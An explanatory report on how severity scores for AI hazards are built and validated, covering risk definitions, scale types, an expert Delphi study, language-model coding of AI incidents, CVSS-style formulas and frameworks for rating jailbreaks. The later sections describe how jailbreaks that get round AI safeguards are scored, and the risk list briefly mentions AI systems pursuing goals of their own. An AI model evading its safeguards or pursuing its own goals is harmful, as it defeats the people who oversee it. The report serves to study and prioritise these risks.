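# Severity ratings for AI hazards: how expert scores are made, read and tested

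## What a severity score claims and what would validate it

A severity score is a number on a fixed scale that represents how bad the harm from a hazard would be. Product regulators and safety engineers have long sorted hazards by severity, and researchers and companies now do the same for artificial intelligence. Typically, the score is the average of several experts' ratings. Such scores are in demand because nobody has the money or staff to work on every hazard at once. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,612 risks collected from 65 earlier classifications.

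Suppose a panel gives AI-assisted cyberattack a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and AI-assisted fraud 6.8 (both values are invented). A reader can probably conclude that the panel, on average, rated cyberattack above fraud. The scores alone don't establish that cyberattack is 1.8 points worse, or about a quarter worse, that it will do more harm over the next five years, or that it should get more of the budget. Each of these conclusions needs a different kind of support from outside the scores.

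### Hazard, harm, severity, likelihood and risk

Risk analysts have struggled to agree on what "risk" means. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a textbook chapter, retells the risk researcher Stan Kaplan's story that the young Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word, which gave up after four years and asked each author to explain his own meaning. The society's later glossary (2018) lists seven definitions of risk instead of choosing one.

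A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as AI software that helps criminals break into hospital networks. The *harm* is the injury or loss that follows, such as cancelled operations, ransom payments and perhaps deaths. *Severity* is how much harm the hazard leads to, if it leads to any. *Likelihood* is the probability that a stated harm occurs within a stated period.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product-safety standards are based, defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this definition to AI. Kaplan and Garrick's older definition, from 1981, adds a scenario, so that a risk consists of something that can happen, how likely it is and what would follow. *Expected harm* is one way to combine probability and severity. It is the sum of the harm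 in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, expressed in real units such as deaths or dollars.

Lists of AI hazards don't always make these distinctions. Slattery and colleagues sorted their collection into 24 categories, which they describe as "hazards or harms". These include "environmental harm", which is a kind of damage, and "governance failure", which is a condition that leaves other hazards unmanaged. To rate the severity of governance failure, a rater must first decide which of the resulting cyberattacks, frauds and accidents to attribute to it. Two raters can decide this differently even if they agree about everything that will happen.

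### Harm if it happens, and harm to expect

Surveys often merge the question of how bad a harm would be if it happened with the question of how much harm to expect over some period. The answers can rank hazards in opposite orders.

In the hospital cyberattack example, using invented figures for one year, there is a 90% chance of no damage, a 9% chance of an attack that costs $10 million and a 1% chance of one that costs $1 billion. Expected harm is 0.09 × $10 million + 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10.9 million. In the one year in ten when an attack does damage, the average cost is $109 million. By comparison, invoice fraud with AI-cloned voices has a 90% chance of costing the same hospitals $20 million.

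| Hazard | Likelihood of harm in the year | Average harm if it occurs | Expected harm for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cyberattack | 10% | $109 million | $10.9 million |
| Voice-clone fraud | 90% | $20 million | $18 million |

A rater who considers how much harm each hazard would do if it happened puts cyberattack far ahead of fraud, while one who considers the harm over a year puts fraud ahead. Both are right about the question they had in mind, but averaging their ratings gives a number that isn't a valid answer to either question.

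The Society for Risk Analysis distinguishes these quantities in its glossary. It lists the expected number of deaths in a year as a measure of risk, and the expected number of deaths *given* a specific event as a measure of vulnerability. It also warns that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk "but not otherwise". The hospital example shows why. Most years cost nothing and about one in a hundred costs a billion dollars, so a hospital group that sets aside the expected $10.9 million has more than it needs in most years and far too little in the others. Expected harm is useful, but it is a poor substitute for knowing the spread of outcomes.

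AI surveys and frameworks differ in whether they rate severity separately from likelihood. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives an example entry for a language model that produces biased text, with one field for severity ("critical", meaning possible injuries to multiple people) and another for likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. A rare but permanent harm can then get the same score as a frequent but temporary one, and readers can't tell from the score which kind it is.

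*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise, a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its "mean severity" combines how bad a harm would be with how probable it is over five years. That is a legitimate quantity, but readers will likely take "severity" to mean how bad the harm would be if the hazard occurred. The phrase "most severe expected harms" on the project's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also mixes the two ideas.

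A severity score also depends on what the harm is compared with. One expert in the study asked whether the scale meant absolute harm or harm relative to a world without the AI system. The choice matters a lot for fraud, because criminals stole money by telephone long before voice cloning. A rater who counts all fraud that involves AI will give a higher number than one who counts only the fraud that AI adds.

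### What arithmetic the numbers allow

Even with the question settled, 8.6 and 6.8 may be less like ordinary numbers than they look. The standard account comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years on whether anyone can measure human sensation, with a scale of loudness as its test case, and had failed to agree. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to call any assignment of numerals by rule a measurement, and then to ask what the rule permits. He distinguished four types of scale:

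- On a *nominal* scale the numerals are only labels, like the numbers on football shirts, so one may count cases and find the most common category.
- On an *ordinal* scale the numerals give an order but no distances, as with the hardness of minerals, so one may also take medians and percentiles.
- On an *interval* scale equal differences between numerals mean equal differences in the thing itself, as with degrees Celsius, so one may also compare differences and take means and standard deviations.
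- On a *ratio* scale there is a true zero as well, as with length or a count of deaths, so one may also say that one value is twice another.

Ranking cyberattack as worse than fraud requires an ordinal scale. Calling it "1.8 points worse" requires an interval scale for the difference to be meaningful, and calling it "a quarter worse" requires a ratio scale.

Stevens distinguishes the types of scale by transforming the numbers and checking whether they still serve their purpose. If a scale works as well after every value is squared, it is not an interval scale. Squaring 8.6 and 6.8, then dividing by ten to return to a ten-point range, gives 7.4 and 4.6. Cyberattack still ranks higher, but the gap grows from 1.8 points to 2.8, and "about a quarter worse" becomes "60% worse". If nothing in the raters' instructions makes the original numbers more correct than the squared ones, neither the gap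 nor the percentage carries information about harm.

Most severity scales start out as ordinal. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, describes a European scheme with four categories of injury, from harm that first aid can treat to lasting damage or death. Anyone can agree on the order of the categories, but the order gives no reason to think the steps between them are equal, and numbering the categories 1 to 4 would not change that. Stevens accepted that researchers routinely average ordinal scores and often learn something from it, but he cautioned that these averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

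Statisticians have long disputed how much authority Stevens's scheme should have. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he wanted researchers to use only statistics whose results hold under every equally legitimate representation, as a comparison of lengths holds in both inches and centimetres. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use his categories to choose statistical methods ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. They may well be right, but a reader of severity scores only needs to know whether "1.8 points" refers to an amount of harm. Better data analysis won't settle that if no one defined what a point stands for.

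### Reliability, validity and calibration

A severity scale has no fixed points until someone supplies them, usually as *anchors*, written descriptions of what each point on the scale stands for. A thermometer's maker, by contrast, can mark 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then divide the range between them by equal volumes of expansion. Anyone who doubts the thermometer can repeat the check.

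Researchers choose the anchors for a severity scale, and their choices differ. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, cites a definition under which catastrophic harm means thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" begins above a million deaths or at $100 billion. An attack that kills 5,000 people is catastrophic under the first definition but "severe", one level lower, in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues initially set the study's financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it tenfold after a pilot, partly because some AI-related damage already seemed to exceed the lower figure every year. The change was sensible, but with thresholds that vary this much, a reader can't compare "catastrophic" ratings from two studies without checking the anchors of both.

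The *reliability* of a severity score is how far the same hazard gets the same score from different raters or on different occasions. Its *validity* is how far it measures what its users take it to measure. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is reliable but wrong. Similarly, the members of a panel could agree on scores that are too high because they all read the same alarming newspaper. Agreement among experts is evidence of reliability, but it supports validity only if the experts have some way of knowing how severe the hazard is beyond one another's opinions.

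Three forms of validity matter most for severity scores. *Content validity* means that the scale covers the harms it should. The Delphi study's scale covers ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy, but not harm to animals or AI systems. Its experts gave low ratings to risks to AI welfare, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading those ratings as a judgment that the subject is unimportant. The list of hazards can also have gaps. Slattery and colleagues found that the classifications they reviewed mentioned, on average, 8 of their 24 categories, so a ranking based on only one of those classifications would usually omit most of the categories.

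*Convergent validity* means agreement with other measures of the same thing. Besides rating severity, the experts in the Delphi study picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures, but overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth by severity. It's unclear which list is more trustworthy, since experts rated severity only within their own fields, while everyone voted on concerns. Agreement between the lists is fairly weak support for the severity ratings, because the same people answered both questions and any mistake they shared would affect both sets of answers.

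*Predictive validity*, or agreement with later outcomes, is the form of validity that decision-makers should care about most. The test depends on which question the raters answered. If they scored how much harm a hazard would do if it struck, the test is whether higher-scoring hazards do more damage when they strike. If they scored expected harm over five years, the test is whether higher-scoring hazards do more total damage over those years, counting hazards that did not strike as zero. A score that mixes the two questions has no clear test. Either test needs data on outcomes, but according to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for the vast majority of risks.

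A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events to which she gives a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. A severity score of 8.6 can't be calibrated or miscalibrated because it doesn't state a probability. "A 10% chance of more than a million deaths by 2030" does, but its calibration can be judged only as part of a set of many such forecasts, because a single 10% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as a summary of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Even perfectly calibrated forecasts may not help set priorities. If a tenth of all hazards lead to disaster, a panel that gives every hazard 10% is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose which hazard to work on.

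Producing a severity score that can support a decision takes several steps. Someone has to define the harm, the period and the points of the scale, collect the ratings, and average them in a way the scale permits. They then have to check whether the raters agree and use the scale in the same way, test the scores against outcomes and forecasts, and choose how to pool judgments from experts who differ in skill. If the decision depends on how much harm to expect, as a budget or an insurance premium does, the last step is to replace the score with an estimate in deaths or dollars.

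## How severity scores are produced

Researchers and companies produce severity scores for AI in three main ways. They ask a panel of experts how bad a hazard will be, they read reports of past incidents and assign each incident a level of harm, or they answer a fixed list of questions about a flaw in a product and use a formula to convert the answers into a number.

These methods score different things, even when the numbers look alike. A panel usually scores a whole category of hazard over years to come, an incident coder scores one event that has already happened, and a formula usually scores one weakness in one piece of software. An 8.6 for AI-assisted cyberattack therefore can't be compared with an 8.6 for a bug in a web server.

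### Asking a panel of experts

Saeri and colleagues document the method of their Delphi study in enough detail for a reader to trace a panel score from the invitation email to the published average.

The team recruited experts in four ways. It emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public sign-up form, and approached others through professional networks. It could track responses only to the emails and nominations. It invited 826 people in these two ways, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the final 272 participants, the other 109 came through the form and the networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and ignored them. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well be more worried about it than experts who don't, and Saeri and colleagues list this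 among the study's limitations.

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The panel came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. Universities were the most common employer, and only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company.

Each participant then marked which of the 24 risks they had expertise in, which nobody verified, and rated severity only for those. The groups ranged from 34 experts for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems, so the study's 24 averages come from 24 overlapping but different panels. When dangerous capabilities rank above environmental harm, the ranking compares 120 people's ratings of one risk with 34 people's ratings of the other. If specialists tend to find their own subject alarming, and some specialisms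 do so more than others, part of the ranking reflects the specialists rather than the hazards. Having everyone rate everything would give every risk the same panel, but experts in data-centre emissions would then be estimating the danger of engineered pathogens.

For every risk in their field, the experts considered the five years to September 2030 under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For each scenario, the experts each split 100 percentage points across five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Anchors described what each level meant in each of the ten areas of harm.

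To get from those points to a score, the levels become the numbers 1 to 5, and each number counts in proportion to the points on it:

mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Here p₁ is the share of points on negligible, p₂ the share on minor, and so on. Suppose an expert puts 5 points on negligible, 10 on minor, 35 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. The score is 0.05 + 0.20 + 1.05 + 1.20 + 1.00, or 3.50. A risk's published mean severity is the average of these scores across everyone who rated that risk.

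Saeri and colleagues asked experts to spread points across the severity levels because a single choice of level would have hidden how unsure each expert was. Taking the mean hides much of that uncertainty again, since different spreads can have the same mean. An expert who puts 50 points on substantial and 50 on severe scores 3.50, but so could an expert who puts some points on catastrophic. The study therefore reports the average number of points on "catastrophic" next to the mean.

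The second figure is the average share of points that experts put on catastrophe. *AI Priority Risk View*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's interactive results page, describes it as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but experts did not have to choose a single level. A figure of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone put 20 points on catastrophe, or from one in which a fifth of the experts were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. The actual responses fell somewhere between these extremes, since Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply on how many points to give catastrophe.

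The survey had three rounds. In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October and November, they saw histograms of the previous round's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

Two details of the feedback could have affected the answers. The survey filled in each expert's earlier ratings, which saved people a lot of work but also made changing nothing the easiest option, so an unchanged rating in November might reflect either conviction or fatigue. The experts also saw a language model's summary of the comments. The paper reproduces the summary on AI systems pursuing their own goals, which condenses 12 comments and includes the judgment that "skepticism dominates" about mitigations. Those few comments and the model's emphasis may have considerably influenced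 the ratings in a field that 125 experts had claimed as theirs.

The severity scores in this Delphi study are averages taken after the experts had read one another's reasons, and they don't represent a consensus of the panel. The study formally tested for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not on severity, because the usual consensus thresholds don't suit probability distributions.

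### What the panel's scores look like

Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Experts who claimed the field | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
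| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI as a weapon or to build one. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, accident or goals that conflict with human ones. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

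The top five risks are too close to rank by mean severity. Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth on a scale that spans four points, and three of them tie to two decimal places. The probabilities of catastrophe differ far more. Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same mean, yet the experts gave catastrophe a probability of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. The levels below catastrophe must therefore have contributed more to the mean for false information.

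The intervals come from bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the experts' answers and recalculates the average for each. They show how much the average depends on which experts happened to take part. They don't account for the possibility that the whole panel is wrong, so an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% doesn't mean that the real probability of catastrophe is probably in that range.

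Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean probability of catastrophic harm of at least 10%. These figures don't show that a catastrophe by 2030 is nearly certain. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from their answers because the risk categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one disaster may count towards several of the 18 figures.

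With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Even the smallest reduction is several times the gap between the first and fifth risks in the table, so a quoted score depends much more on the scenario than on which of the top five risks it describes. The probability of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities (to 12%) and competitive dynamics (to 7%). Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

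We probably can't learn much about mitigation from these reductions. The same experts rated both scenarios, and someone who has just read that governments and companies are making sensible efforts will naturally lower the number. The description was also deliberately short, so one expert may have pictured compulsory safety testing and another a few voluntary guidelines. The highest probabilities of catastrophe fell furthest, which could mean that experts think those risks are easier to reduce, that work on them is already under way, or that a high number has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

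The experts also each listed up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on the most lists (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each).

Competitive dynamics and false information are both in the top five by severity, but neither is in the top five concerns. The way the taxonomy divides risks may partly explain this. "False information" covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently, while deliberate campaigns and the erosion of shared facts are separate categories, and experts voted for those instead. Overreliance differs by twelve places between the two rankings, which is harder to explain this way. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may seem more vivid, or that the experts care about something the severity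 scale doesn't capture. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because the scale had no column for psychological harm and the study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties.

### Coding incidents that have already happened

Severity scores can also rate what AI has already done, instead of relying on experts' views about the future. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly news stories, submitted by members of the public and specialists. Simon Mylius, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, built a tool that uses a language model to read these reports and assign harm levels. The tool became the AI Incident Tracker, which, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, now covers 1,600 incidents.

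Mylius took the scale's categories of harm from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity for future versions of the framework, so Mylius added levels with quantifiable criteria. Saeri and colleagues later adapted their scale from CSET's framework and Mylius's scale, which is why the tracker and the Delphi study use such similar levels.

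*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that makes two separate requests to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for each incident. In the first, the model reads all the reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms by category and assigns a type of risk. In the second, it sees only the structured list and rates the severity of each harm. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports was contributing to wrong classifications. If a newspaper calls a chatbot's mistake a disaster but the only recorded harm is one customer's loss of $800, the rating should depend on the $800. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision, so a person can look up why an incident got its severity level.

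Each incident receives a set of severity ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical study of the tracker's data, uses 30 ratings per incident, three for each of ten kinds of harm. The three ratings cover harm directly associated with the incident, secondary harm, and harm that the coder inferred from the available information. A single severity figure for an incident is therefore either one of these ratings or a combination of them. Mylius warns that a given level in one category isn't equivalent to the same level in another, so a plain average isn't a valid way to combine them.

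Averaging can also make a severe incident look trivial. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes the current scale as having 13 categories of harm, with "negligible" including incidents with no reported harm of that type. A fraud that caused a severe financial loss and no other harm would get a 4 for finance and a 1 in each of the other twelve categories, for an average of about 1.2. The three categories added to the original ten include psychological harm and epistemic harm, which covers some of what the Delphi scale left out.

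Mylius's early, informal spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human reader would give. These differences seemed more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. On the Delphi study's version of the five-point scale, a two-point difference separates a financial loss of at most $1 million from one of at least $100 million.

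The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm, giving 100 pairs of severity ratings. The project measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers' agreement was 0.31, conventionally labelled "fair". They then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus rating for each item. The project compared eight language models' ratings with this consensus, and several models reached an agreement of 0.31 or higher without any changes to their instructions.

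This comparison supports the models less than it seems to. The human figure compares two people's separate first readings, each with its own mistakes, while the models' figures compare one reading with an agreed answer. The agreed answer is easier to match because discussion has presumably removed some of the mistakes. If we assume that each rating is the truth plus random error, two raters who agree at 0.31 would each agree with the truth at about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. A language model could therefore score well above the human baseline and still be a worse coder than either reviewer.

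The pilot also tested whether a model gives the same answer when it rates the same incident three times. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 94% of the time on average across the project's five classification tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time, although Haiku was among the models that most clearly exceeded the human baseline on severity. The pilot used only ten incidents and two reviewers, so these figures alone are a weak basis for choosing between the models.

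The tracker's page now says that the tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. The pilot suggests that this is accurate but weak support for the tracker, because the two humans didn't agree very well. The project plans a larger validation study and asks readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative until it is done.

Levels also lose information that some reports contain. On the Delphi study's scale, an incident with 3 deaths and one with 90 are both "substantial". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) instead asks a language model for a lower and an upper bound on the amount of harm, in a unit such as injuries, and adds up the harm for each period. This preserves the difference between 3 and 90, but it works only for countable harms. The evaluation used one run of one model, so it did not test whether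 a second run would produce the same bounds.

Incident coding rates harm that has actually occurred, which is a big advantage over a panel. But people submit incidents voluntarily, so the database overrepresents whatever journalists and volunteers notice. The tracker rates single events, so it misses harm that builds up gradually, such as lost jobs. A hazard that hasn't yet caused an incident gets no rating, however dangerous it is.

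### Computing a score with a formula

Computer-security teams also have to triage, with far more items to sort, and they have long used formulas to do it. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Version 3.1, from 2019, is a good example of the method because the whole calculation fits in a few lines.

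An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about the flaw. Four concern how easily an attacker could exploit it: from how far away, under how demanding conditions, with what access rights, and with or without some action by a legitimate user. Three concern the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether an attacker can read its data, alter it, or put the system out of action. The last asks whether the damage spreads beyond the component that has the flaw. If it doesn't, the formula is:

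impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × distance × conditions × access × user action

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

Every answer has a fixed value. Losses of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) each get 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. If there is no impact, the score is 0. For distance, an attack over the internet gets 0.85, and one that requires physical contact with the machine gets 0.2.

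Two invented flaws happen to produce the scores 8.6 and 6.8. An attacker can reach both over the internet without an account.

| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for the attack | Easy (0.77) | Demanding (0.44) |
| Action by a legitimate user | Not needed (0.85) | Needed (0.62) |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability | High, low, low | High, high, none |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 1.62 |
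| Impact | 4.70 | 5.18 |
| Score | 8.6 | 6.8 |

Flaw B does more damage by the formula's measure, but flaw A scores higher because it is easier to exploit. The CVSS score, which FIRST describes as a measure of severity, therefore combines damage with ease of exploitation. Ease of exploitation is close to likelihood but isn't the same, since an easy attack may interest nobody. The impact part of the score doesn't measure harm to people. A flaw gets the same base score in a hospital's records system as on a hobbyist's home server, though analysts can account for the setting by answering optional questions.

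Weights such as 6.42 and 8.22 summarise expert opinion about past flaws, not measurements of the damage those flaws went on to cause. According to FIRST's specification, a working group sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical, and then, with the consultancy Deloitte, adjusted the formula until it reproduced those classes. Version 4.0, from 2023, dropped the formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, had experts compare examples from the groups, and used the comparisons to build a table from which a calculator looks up the score. This arguably makes the role of expert judgment clearer, since precise-looking constants no longer obscure it.

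A formula guarantees that the same answers always give the same score, but not that two analysts will give the same answers about the same flaw.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has adapted CVSS for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is based on the idea that a flaw becomes more dangerous inside a system that can act on its own. In version 0.5, a draft from 2025, the analyst first works out a CVSS score, then rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tool use and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. These ratings are added to give a total between 0 and 10. The final score is the average of the CVSS score and this total, multiplied by a factor of at most 1 that depends on whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw.

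Flaw A has a CVSS score of 8.6. If attackers already use it, the factor is 1, and its AIVSS score is 8.8 in a highly autonomous agent whose features total 9, but 5.8 in a simple agent whose features total 3. The 5.8 is well below the CVSS score, even though adding an agent has presumably not made the flaw any safer. This happens because AIVSS averages the two numbers, which lowers the score whenever the features total less than the CVSS score. A reader who compared this 5.8 with flaw B's 6.8 in ordinary software could easily fix the wrong flaw first. The equal weights also need justification, since one point for memory counts as much as one point for autonomy, and the ten features together count as much as everything in CVSS.

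### Formulas for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting around an AI model's safeguards with unusual prompts. Several organisations now score jailbreaks so that developers know which to fix first.

0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses the most transparent of these formulas. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines four fractions between 0 and 1: the share of AI vendors affected (weight 0.25), the share of models affected (0.15), the share of test subjects the technique transfers to (0.30), and the average fidelity of the output (0.30). The score is the weighted sum multiplied by ten. In 0DIN's example, the four fractions are 0.6, 0.7, 0.667 and 0.8, and the score is 6.95.

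Equal weights would give that example nearly the same score, 6.9, but the choice of weights matters more when the fractions are less alike. Suppose one jailbreak affects every vendor and model, transfers to no other subject and has a fidelity of 0.5, while another affects a fifth of vendors and models but scores 1 on both transfer and fidelity. 0DIN's weights give them 5.5 and 6.8, while equal weights give them about 6.3 and 6.0, which reverses their order. 0DIN gives more weight to vendors than to models because a technique that works against different companies is a broader problem than one that works on several products of the same company. That is a sensible reason to set the vendor weight (0.25) above the model weight (0.15), but it doesn't explain why 0DIN chose those values instead of, say, 0.35 and 0.05.

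The largest developers have been working towards a common system. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework for jailbreaks that it had worked on with partners in its Glasswing programme. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among those partners and describes the draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since released its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.

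As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports, the Forum's draft has four ratings, each from 0 to 3:

- *Capability gain* is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with existing models and tools. A 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards.
- *Capability scope* is how widely it applies, from one specific task (0) to at least two unrelated categories of cyber activity (3).
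- *Ease of deployment* is how little skill and supervision it needs, from constant expert steering (0) to near-automatic use by a novice (3).
- *Ease of discovery* is how easily someone could find it, from a search that takes great expense or privileged access (0) to a technique that anyone can look up (3).

The framework groups the ratings under severity and likelihood, then adds the two scores to reach a final grade from low to critical. Addition alone would let one rating compensate for another. A jailbreak rated 3 for capability gain and 1 for everything else has the same total as one rated 3 for ease of discovery and 1 for everything else, although the first gives attackers far more. The Forum limits this by making capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. It reasons that a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they can't already get has no significance for the rating,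 however easy it is to find. This argument from the score's purpose is fairly good, but it doesn't establish how many points of discovery should offset a point of scope. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

A rating of 0 means that a company should handle a jailbreak through its ordinary policies and security processes, though the jailbreak may still be harmful. The framework measures capability gain against the models and tools available at the time, so the zero point moves. As freely available tools improve, a jailbreak that rates 3 in 2026 could rate 0 in 2028 without any change in what it lets an attacker do. This suits a team deciding what to fix this week, but it can mislead anyone using the ratings to judge whether AI models are getting safer. Average ratings could fall year after year simply because attackers no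 longer need the jailbreaks.

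## Writing the scale: outcome, period, scenario and anchors

The jailbreak ratings measure capability gain over the tools attackers already have, so their meaning depends on a baseline chosen before rating began. The designers of a severity scale for AI hazards have to make similar choices about which harms count and to whom, what it takes for AI to have caused them, what period and scenario to consider, and whether raters should assume that the harm occurs. If the designers leave any of these open, raters will each make their own choice, and the average will mix answers to different questions.

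### Choices to make before anyone rates

For decades, safety engineers concentrated on physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) explains that governments and researchers now want them to count other harms too, especially the ways AI can reinforce systemic harms. CSET's framework has separate categories for tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy.

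Intangible harms are harder to agree on. CSET's annotators, who worked through about 100 incidents, disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened. In one incident, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress. Leaving out intangible harms would make ratings more consistent, but the ratings would then miss much of what people fear from AI.

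The designers also have to decide who or what can suffer the harm. In the Delphi study, experts who rated risks to AI welfare had to adapt the column for human and civil rights to AI systems, which they found difficult. One expert thought AI suffering was extremely unlikely but could exceed the suffering in all factory farming by many orders of magnitude, an answer that fits no level on the scale.

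Deciding whether AI caused a harm is harder still. CSET counts a harm as an AI harm only if it would have been avoided had the AI system been absent or behaved differently. By this test, the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi was not an AI harm, even though the train ran on AI, because staff had not set the brakes after maintenance. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 does count, because the car's model was poor at recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians.

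The test works only if people agree on what AI is, and CSET leaves that definition to its users. One expert in the Delphi study listed the deaths in the Boeing crashes among those that opaque AI had already caused. The crashes killed 346 people, but many engineers would call the flight-control software involved ordinary automation.

Raters also need to know which alternative to compare the harm with. The expert who asked whether the scale meant absolute or relative harm described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Compared with an accurate blood test, the formula leads to more deaths. But the expert said those patients' insurance might not cover the blood test, and asked whether that should change the amount of harm.

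Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because they thought that three years would tie experts too closely to current AI systems, and that ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful. That seems reasonable, but raters also need to know whether to consider the worst single event in those years or all the harm added together. Fraud, for example, consists of millions of small thefts, so its total harm is far greater than the harm from any one of them.

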